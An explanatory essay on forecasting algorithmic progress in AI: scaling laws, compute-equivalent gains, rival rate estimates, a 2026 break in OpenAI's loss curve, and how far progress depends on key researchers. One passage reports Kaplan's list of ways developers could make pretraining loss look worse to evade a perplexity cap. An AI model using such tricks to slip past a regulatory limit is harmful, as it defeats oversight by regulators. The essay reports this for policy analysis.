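# Predicting Algorithmic Progress in AI, and How Far It Depends on Key Researchers

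## What algorithmic progress is, and what it would mean to predict it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement that comes from better methods or data rather than more computing power. If two companies train models on the same chips for the same number of weeks and one model is more capable, the difference is algorithmic. One writer for *Gradient Updates*, an opinion newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, prefers the term "software progress" because most of the gain may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. The older term is still the usual one, and it covers both.

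People disagree about how much of this kind of progress anyone can forecast, and how far it depends on a few exceptional people. Discussing either question requires some vocabulary, partly because "forecast" and "depend" each have several meanings.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of setting them. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts with random parameters. The training text is a long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

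The penalty for each guess is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. The average penalty over a body of text is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same measurement on another scale. A loss of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 2³ = 8, the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining as the source of the intelligence in modern AI, which the field's other techniques mostly harness.

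A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a problem-solver, and much of that work now uses reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts many math or programming problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of post-training.

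Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links compute to loss, in its simplest form

L = E + A / C^α

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. (Fuller versions treat the number of parameters and the amount of data separately, since the same operations can pay for a bigger model or for a longer training run.) Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found an α of 0.093 for small models. At that value, ten times the compute leaves about 81 percent of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase leaves 81 percent of that. The returns shrink, but they shrink on schedule, which is why companies can plan very large training runs around the formula.

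Better methods change the constants, and some of the biggest changes have come from a model's architecture, the layout of its computations. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design before 2017, processes tokens one after another and carries a memory of fixed size from each to the next. A Transformer relates each token directly to all the earlier ones instead of carrying such a memory, and in training it can process every position at once. A mixture-of-experts model is usually a Transformer with one part replaced. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes replacing the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, with many smaller "expert" blocks. Each token passes through only a few of them, so the model can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

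### Putting a number on a better method

The usual unit of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out how to calculate it. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new one, using the same compute C for each. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the second model's better performance. The gain is C′/C. If an old method needs 10²¹ operations to reach a given loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁰, the gain is 10²¹ / (2.5 × 10²⁰) = 4, which for someone with a fixed budget is equivalent to having four times as many chips.

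That factor of 4 applies at one level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For many methods, f is roughly constant. An improvement is scale-dependent if f changes with compute, usually increasing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design might give a gain of 1.1× at 10²⁰ operations and 4× at 10²⁵.

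Because gains depend on scale, even a simple yearly figure is ambiguous. In Davidson's other invented case, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the year's gain is a little over 3×. But if the company runs the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget, the 2025 methods could match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which makes the gain 2.5×. Both calculations cover the same discoveries, but the first also counts the effect of using them with more computation.

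An efficiency gain also makes sense only relative to a starting point. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Had AlexNet's makers stopped training after 62 passes through their data, the same later inventions would have counted as a 30-fold reduction. Reductions like this are catch-up progress, which lowers the compute needed to reach an ability that models already have, while frontier progress makes the best models better. The two don't necessarily move together, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separately estimates how much ability rises for a fixed amount of compute and how much compute falls for a fixed ability.

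Some useful inventions barely show up in the unit. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a way of organising a Transformer's calculations on the chip, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. For other inventions, the measured gain varies widely between tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI method for training models on human preferences, gave a gain of more than 3,900× for following instructions and none on many other language tests.

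### What there is to forecast

The forecasting site Metaculus once called algorithmic progress a "key, unsolved challenge" for anyone trying to predict AI. Its first batch of questions included whether the number of conceptual insights would keep growing in a straight line through 2019, and how few frames of Atari play a program would need by 2020 to reach a set level of skill. The first is about ideas and the second is about efficiency, so a forecaster could easily get one right and the other wrong. Forecasts of algorithmic progress have at least six targets worth distinguishing.

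| Target | A question of that kind |
|---|---|
| Overall rate | By what factor will the compute for a given loss fall next year? |
| Size of the next step | Will any single new method give more than 3×? |
| Location | Will it be in architecture, the optimiser, data, post-training or the use of hardware? |
| Form | What is the idea, in enough detail to write the code? |
| Date | When will a leading model first use it? |
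| Abilities | What will models do afterwards that they could not do before? |

The rate of progress looks like the easiest thing to predict, and the writer in Epoch AI's newsletter sees a decent case for "several times per year" as a description of the recent past. But a rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains mixture-of-experts Transformers on ever larger budgets. Its gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×. A forecast of 63 percent annual growth could therefore come true every year without the company discovering anything.

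Lumpiness is the degree to which total progress comes from a few large steps instead of many small ones, and it determines how the rate of progress relates to the size of single steps. If there are hundreds of small steps a year, the surprises roughly cancel, so a trend line predicts the rate well even if nobody can name a single upcoming invention. But when progress comes from one big step a decade, the slope of the trend line depends mostly on whether the period it was fitted to includes that step.

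Algorithmic innovations can occur in many parts of a model's design and training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations in two prominent open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They fall into six categories: architecture, data, more efficient computation per step, scaling laws, methods for spreading training over many chips, and the training process, which includes the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters). A single model can combine several kinds of innovation. For example, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts architecture, a form of attention that compresses the data the model must hold in memory, and training in low-precision arithmetic to save computation.

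People do forecast location. In *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025) named two likely channels: synthetic or better-pruned training data, and architectures that learn more from the same data than Transformers do. They expected small models to dominate unless both channels succeeded. That forecast is useful to an investor or a regulator, but it gives no date and no method that an engineer could build. A complete forecast of form would itself be the discovery, because describing a future optimiser in working detail amounts to inventing it.

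A forecast can be right about one target and wrong about another, and the clearest example is loss and ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a composite measure of ability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Even a perfect prediction of o3's loss would have given no reason to expect a better model than GPT-4o. Kaplan's figures, as cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so ranking the two models by loss puts them in the wrong order.

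Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while post-training improved ability. A forecaster who extended that flat trend into 2026 would have been wrong about loss as well as ability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that loss then began to fall about seven times faster. The split between loss and ability was milder in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds that among models with equal loss, ability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

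Loss is still useful. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss. That claim is sweeping, but scaling laws give no grounds for disputing it, because they have no term for particular skills.

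### Three senses of depending on key researchers

"AI progress depends on a few key researchers" can also mean several things. It can mean that a few people invent a large share of the methods that leading models use, that the whole field would slow if they left, or that some results would never come without them.

A tally of who is credited with innovations gives some evidence of who produced them, but the evidence is biased. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite work from their own organisation, and in the tally for DeepSeek's model, DeepSeek itself had developed 5 of the 17 innovations. Whether the field would slow without a researcher depends on counterfactual delay, which is how much later a result would have come if its discoverer had not found it. A key researcher in the strict sense is someone whose absence would measurably delay the whole field. A person who takes ideas from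 one company to another may badly hurt the first company without being a key researcher in this sense.

A team can produce a large share of a field's output even if its absence would delay the field only slightly. Suppose that one team finds six of the ten methods that leading models adopt in a year, and that in each case a rival team was a month away from the same result. Without the first team, each of the six methods would arrive a month late. The field would end up about a month behind if the six don't depend on one another, and up to six months behind if each builds on the one before. Multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams find the same result independently, suggests that such short delays are common.

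If the rivals were three years behind, the field would slow badly without the team, but others would still find all six methods. A large delay therefore does not imply a permanent loss. Of the three claims, permanent loss is the hardest to believe for this kind of work, because anyone with enough chips can test a method that lowers a model's loss, and other people keep looking for such methods. Even if nobody else would have had an idea in the same form, a different idea may yield the same gain.

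Skills that rivals lack could make delays long. Researchers speak of research taste, the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth trying, and of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and find hard to write down. Both would make a person slow, though not impossible, to replace.

### Why policy turns on both

Many proposals for controlling AI work by counting chips, and they become less effective as algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of algorithmic progress of about 3× a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, so an agreement that monitors only the largest training runs would soon miss some of the runs it was meant to cover. The agreement has to include smaller runs from the start or add them over time,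 and deciding how much smaller requires a forecast of the rate.

Rules that limit the models themselves also involve the other targets. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider Pachocki's idea of a cap on pretraining loss. They support it, but warn that companies would keep discovering methods they were not yet allowed to use. Those methods could leak or be stolen, or a company could release them all at once when the cap ended. Kaplan worries that developers would respond to a limit on pretraining by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

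A government might instead target people, by recruiting leading researchers, restricting what they may study or persuading them to stop. This would postpone each discovery only by the counterfactual delay, which is how much longer others would take to make it. If rivals are a month behind, that is roughly a month per discovery, however famous the researchers are. High salaries don't imply a longer delay, because a company may rationally pay a fortune to be first by a month. The government would also need to predict where the next large improvement will come from, because restricting the best architecture researchers achieves little if it comes from data.

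## The rate of progress: steady trends and a sudden break

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Based on more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a wide interval of about 2 to 22 months. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁴ operations to train, methods from 8 months later would need about 5 × 10²³ to reach the same loss.

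### Getting a rate out of old results

The cleanest way to measure progress is to train models side by side with old and new methods, but nobody did that for a decade's worth of published models. Ho and colleagues worked backwards from what developers had reported. For each model they took the year, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the loss on a standard test text. A scaling law gives the improvement to expect from a larger model and more data. If a model from 2022 beats one from 2016 by more than that, the remainder counts as algorithmic progress. In simplified form, they fitted

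L = E + A / (N·e^(g(t − t₀)))^α + B / (D·e^(h(t − t₀)))^β

where t is the year, and g and h are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token worth more. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better methods multiply effective compute by e^(g + h) each year.

A halving time of m months equals a yearly factor of 2^(12/m). Eight months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8×, which people usually round to 3×. The ends of the interval give 1.5× and 64×. Over two years, the compute needed would fall to about half at the slower rate and to about one four-thousandth at the faster rate.

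The interval is so wide partly because size, data and year all rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also uses one value each of g and h for the whole period, so it gives an average rate even if progress came in bursts, and it couldn't have predicted a burst.

The economist Parker Whitfill has worked on correcting estimates like this one for observational bias. Developers don't assign methods to models at random, so a regression can easily overestimate the effect of compute by including gains that came from methods. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 point of performance, that better methods add 0.6 points a year, and that compute grows about fourfold a year. The true rate of algorithmic progress is then 10^0.6, or about 4× a year. Now suppose that companies with ten times the average compute also have better researchers, whose methods are worth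 an extra 0.2 points. The estimated effect of tenfold compute will be 1.2 points, which leaves only 0.48 points a year for methods. The estimated rate of progress will then be 10^(0.48/1.2), or 2.5× a year. Bias can also make the estimate too high, for example if newer models train on text that looks more like the test.

### Higher numbers for other quantities

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that algorithmic progress was running at about 4× a year. The 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet averages about 1.7× a year, and Amodei thought the pace had since picked up. One reason to take the guess seriously is that the head of a leading company sees methods that outsiders don't, but no published data support it.

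Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives a much higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. Scher split a composite benchmark score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, into levels of ability. For each level, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The median of these lines falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average that weights the levels by Scher's judgement falls by a factor of about 60, which means the required compute halves every two months.

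Scher doesn't expect either number to hold exactly. The forecast for the following year is "maybe 20×", with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. Within that interval, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take between 5 × 10²² and 5 × 10²⁴ a year later.

Critics of the estimate point to compute-heavy models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The first model to reach a level of ability always goes on the trend line, however inefficient it was, because no earlier model reached that level with less compute. If its developer used five times as much compute as the methods of the day required, the next efficient model will seem to have brought a fivefold improvement even if nobody invented anything in between. This is a serious problem over short periods, where one inefficient first model can set the slope, and Scher's data cover only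 about two years.

Even without that problem, there would be no contradiction between 3× and 60×, because they are rates of different things.

| Estimate | Factor per year | What falls or improves |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 (1.5 to 64) | Compute for a given pretraining loss, 2012–2023 |
| Amodei | About 4 | A company head's guess at overall efficiency |
| MIRI, past | 16 to 60 | Compute of the cheapest model at a given ability, 2023–2025 |
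| MIRI, next year | 20 (2 to 200) | The same, as a forecast |

Matching last year's best model is easier than building the first model of its kind, because the developer knows that the goal is possible and can train a small model on text that a larger one wrote. The small model's compute total may leave out the compute used to train the larger one. A company building the first model of its kind has none of these advantages, so the 60× catch-up rate is the wrong one for predicting next year's frontier. But a regulator who wants to know when a dangerous ability will become cheap needs the catch-up rate, and 3× may be far too slow. All these rates still depend on the baseline, as they do for Gundlach and colleagues' imaginary company.

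### How well trend lines predict

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers at Epoch AI tested how well trend lines forecast AI capabilities. They fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record for each of four measures of ability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. The researchers then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, added one more AI model to the record, and repeated the exercise.

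On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onward did poorly. The best predictor was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no change of pace. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. (It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.)

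This is moderately good news for forecasting, because straight lines fit the data on both sides of the change. But using the best-fitting pair of lines requires knowing that reasoning models exist, and nobody could have fitted the second line before the first few of those models came out. Other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the researchers couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

### OpenAI's loss curve

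AI abilities improved faster in 2024, while pretraining at OpenAI seemed to stand still. Pretraining later improved too. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5. It tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. The score, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the usual average penalty per token, but with natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A score of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 percent.

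GPT-4o had that score, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The later reasoning model o3 scored 0.902. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model in November 2026, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model scored 0.732, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 48 percent.

Cotra and Denain, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these data, leaving out the unreleased model and estimating from the fit where the lines met. The estimate was February 2026. Before then, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. The multiple is sensitive to how one draws the lines, and METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten times, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*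 (2026). The wide range is unsurprising because the second line covers only nine months and a handful of models.

Even the low end would have made a forecast badly wrong. A forecast that started from o3's 0.902 in April 2025 and subtracted 0.022 a year would have predicted about 0.867 for November 2026. At that pace, OpenAI would have reached Astra's 0.761 in the second half of 2031.

The "seven times" figure describes how much faster loss fell, which reflects both better methods and more compute, so it doesn't mean algorithmic progress became seven times faster. Converting the fall in loss into an equivalent increase in compute requires the floor E in the scaling law, which OpenAI hasn't published. Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093 and a starting loss of 0.9 can illustrate how much the floor matters. If the floor were zero, a year at the new pace would be worth about 8× more compute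 and a year at the old pace 1.3×. If the floor were 0.5, those figures would be about 200× and 1.8×. The slope got steeper either way, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much in terms of compute.

The old slope may also understate what OpenAI knew how to do. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, had a loss of 0.876, which Mowshowitz notes is about the same as GPT-5.5's. So OpenAI had trained a model with a clearly lower loss a year before the break, then went back to releasing models with higher losses. A line through release dates reflects which models a company chooses to sell as well as its skill at training them.

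### A backlog that arrived all at once

The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI had saved up improvements. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, says it was widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, as two years of research producing results all at once. gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, while outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months. That leaves time to fix the pretraining problems, add two years of ordinary human research, and run one or more larger trainings on chips that OpenAI was not yet fully using. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

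If research was steady and only its release was delayed, the right slope is the average over the whole period. The loss fell by 0.143 from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Astra in November 2026, or about 0.057 a year. That is more than twice the old slope and a little over a third of the new one. Both the flat years and the steep months would then be misleading, and the steep decline should end once the backlog has been released.

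Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. On December 4, Kaplan released Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. 机器之心 describes the 2026 part as a sharp turn downward, but its figures make a weaker case than that. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, a fall of about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, the best released model, later reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November had 0.225. From Mythos Preview to that unreleased model, the loss fell by about 0.043 a year, or about twice the earlier pace. (Anthropic measures loss on different text, so its numbers can't be set against OpenAI's directly.)

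Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading of the same curve, Anthropic's loss does seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept declining before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic didn't. But a smaller acceleration at Anthropic would still need a separate explanation.

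### A flaw in the measurement

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts the possibility, and OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small.

The early line may be too flat because OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Its figures may not correct for that. A tokeniser with longer tokens needs fewer of them for the same text, so each one carries more information and is harder to predict. A model with a total penalty of 270 on a file scores 0.90 per token if the file has 300 tokens and 1.00 if it has 270, although it predicts the text equally well. The change could therefore have hidden real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't explain the drop in 2026, though, unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

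The small sample is less likely to explain the result than it might seem, because every model was tested on the same text, and an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the scores in the same direction. But later models may have improved specifically on this kind of text. The sample is all code, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the boring choices that still bring gains. A company that doubled that share would probably lower its loss on code without learning much about how to train models in general.

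Developers can also shift the loss by accident. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to make it look worse without harming the finished model: a different learning-rate schedule at the end of training, extra training objectives, or test text formatted differently from the training text. Kaplan worries that companies would use these to evade a limit on perplexity. But if developers made such changes between model generations for innocent reasons, the changes would also leave kinks in the curve.

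METR finds no matching break in measures of ability, either in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own equivalent. According to Techkoll's summary, three METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the base model's loss. OpenAI's models would have relied on that skill for their gains before 2026 and on better pretraining afterwards, so total ability grew at about the same pace throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its reports. It fits the earlier history quite well, since reasoning models are models that learned to use long outputs. It also implies that a real break in pretraining need not make AI as a whole improve any faster, at least for a while.

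### AI that helps with the research

The most consequential explanation for the break is that AI models had begun to speed up the work of improving AI. This is plausible, since METR has estimated that AI help accounts for most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. If AI help caused the break, there is no reason for the faster progress to end, and it may get faster still as the models improve.

The timing is evidence against AI help as the whole cause. A model released in February 2026 began training months earlier, with methods that people had found and tested before that, so the help would have had to be large already in 2025. AI help more plausibly contributed to Astra and the unreleased model than started the decline. The unreleased model was 0.029 below Astra, a little over two months ahead of the steep line, so the decline had not stopped by November.

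More compute is part of the backlog explanation, and it could also produce a steep slope without any new ideas. At Anthropic, it can explain only so much. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often much less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that algorithmic progress is now the main source of gains in ability, and that a company might stay at the frontier without any single run ever exceeding 10²⁶. Compute would still be essential for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. However, earlier Claude models may have used far less than 10²⁶ operations, so training compute could still have grown within that limit.

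### Data that would tell them apart

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis, which would be the most useful single addition. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, the improvement came from more compute alone. If they lie below it, the vertical gap is the contribution of methods and data. OpenAI could also measure the compute-equivalent gain directly by training one small model with its 2024 methods and another with its 2026 methods, at a tiny fraction of the cost of Astra.

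OpenAI could also easily check whether the break is an artefact. It could report the penalty per character, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser, and repeat the test on ordinary prose and on code from outside the company. If the break appears in all of these results, it is real.

Neither of these would distinguish a backlog from AI help, because both explanations predict better methods. To tell them apart, outsiders would need a dated list of the improvements in each model that records when someone first showed that each one worked, when it went into a large training run, and how much of the work AI did. If there was a backlog, many of the discoveries would date from 2024 and early 2025, whereas if AI was responsible, they would become more frequent and cluster just before each release. Companies would not want competitors to see such a list, so the evidence may have to come from outside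 evaluators with access to internal records.

Starting from Astra's 0.761, the backlog account's average slope leads to about 0.70 in November 2027, and METR's steep slope leads to about 0.605. Those predictions are far enough apart that one more year of OpenAI's figures should make one of them look clearly wrong.

### Forecasts before and after the break

It is hard to credit anyone outside OpenAI with forecasting this break, because the series was secret until nine months after it happened. Raschka had argued through 2025, against a good deal of opinion, that pretraining was not reaching a plateau, and the data supported him. But that claim was compatible with a rate of either 0.022 or 0.156 a year, and it included no date for a change. OpenAI's staff were much better placed to predict the break. Someone who knew in late 2025 that two years of unused improvements were about to go into one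 model could have predicted a jump without a theory of innovation.

Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring a sudden burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already had in mathematics. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, stresses his warning that methods for understanding and monitoring models may not keep up, so developers should agree on common limits.

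Pachocki has seen OpenAI's unreleased results, which few other forecasters have. But his forecast supports the policy that the same essay recommends, and as chief scientist he has some reason to think well of the company's prospects. A bigger problem is that the forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong, because it is qualified by "conceivably" and "as soon as" and includes no probability or level of loss. A reasonable test would be whether the loss falls faster in 2027 than it did after February 2026, which would put an OpenAI model well below 0.605 by November 2027. A loss of 0.65 would still be extraordinary by the standards of 2022 to 2025, but it would mean that progress had slowed.

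The companies may also choose to slow down. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on the security of its models' parameters. Six weeks of progress on METR's steep line is about 0.018, which would have taken most of a year on the old line.

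## A few large steps or many small ones

A trend is a safer basis for a forecast when it comes from many small improvements rather than a few large ones. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year on average, through about 100 unrelated improvements of 1.1 percent each. By chance, some years will have 90 improvements and others 110, so most years will bring a gain of between 2.7× and 3.3×. Now suppose the same average comes from one large step every five years or so. Each step must cut compute 243-fold (3⁵), and about four years in five will bring no gain. The average is then almost useless for predicting next year.

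The economist Robin Hanson expects most of the value in AI progress to come from many small advances. Research on innovation in general finds this pattern, and Hanson thinks computer science has been no exception. He argued this in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could suddenly get far ahead of all the others, which is more likely if a single discovery can be very valuable.

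Hanson proposed using citations to test how lumpy a field's progress is, reasoning that bigger advances attract more citations, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually unequal citations. But in most disciplines the distribution has nearly the same shape once you divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year, and Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit the same curve. Hanson acknowledged that the test fails if scientists cite papers according to their rank within the field, because every field will then have the same curve, however large its best discoveries are.

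Yudkowsky's evidence for large steps was AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded everything people had learned about Go and then played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one big advance should barely change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one big earthquake barely changes the estimate for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. One of Hanson's readers made a better objection, that results can jump even if every invention is small. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb. None of them alone increased the largest explosion anyone could make, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

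### Taking the Transformer apart

Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000× from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind it by rebuilding and retraining older designs. They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

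| Modern choice and what it replaced | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each layer instead of its output | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of the older layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Best instead of worst learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05× |

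The gains are even smaller in combination. When the researchers reverted four parts at once to make an early-style Transformer, the separate results predicted a 3.55× loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

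Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for inventions they couldn't easily test: about 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenisers. That brought the total to about 76×, which left a factor of 290 to explain.

### An advantage that grows with the budget

The missing factor could come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and fitted a scaling law to each. As compute C rose, the loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.089) for early-style Transformers. (For modern Transformers the exponent was −0.093, so the parts in the table hardly changed the slope.)

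A small difference in exponents has large effects. Let g be how many times as much compute an LSTM needs to match an early-style Transformer trained with compute C. Setting the two losses equal gives

A_T · C^(−0.089) = A_L · (g·C)^(−0.067)

so g is proportional to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33. Every tenfold increase in the budget roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the modern Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2017, the gain was about 77×.

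The other change whose benefit grows with scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that a developer with 100 times more compute should use about 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers corrected this rule with a model called Chinchilla, concluding that both should grow about tenfold. The 2020 rule wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but it wasted more in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain from the correction. They assumed that developers had followed the 2020 rule, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

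For a typical notable model of 2023, with a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the reconstruction is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

where 352 is the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7 is the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6 covers everything else, including mixture-of-experts. Since gains multiply, their shares add up only as logarithms. The base-10 logarithms of the three factors are 2.55, 0.57 and 0.41, for a total of 3.53. The Transformer's share is 2.55/3.53, or 72 percent. With the Chinchilla correction it is 3.12/3.53, or 88 percent. Put another way, the Transformer alone would still give 352×, while all the other changes without it would give about 10×.

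Progress can hardly be lumpier than this, which makes it very hard to predict when the next large step will come. If steps like these arrive at random, two in eleven years are compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from one every 1.5 years to one every 45 years (a 95 percent interval).

### How far to trust the reconstruction

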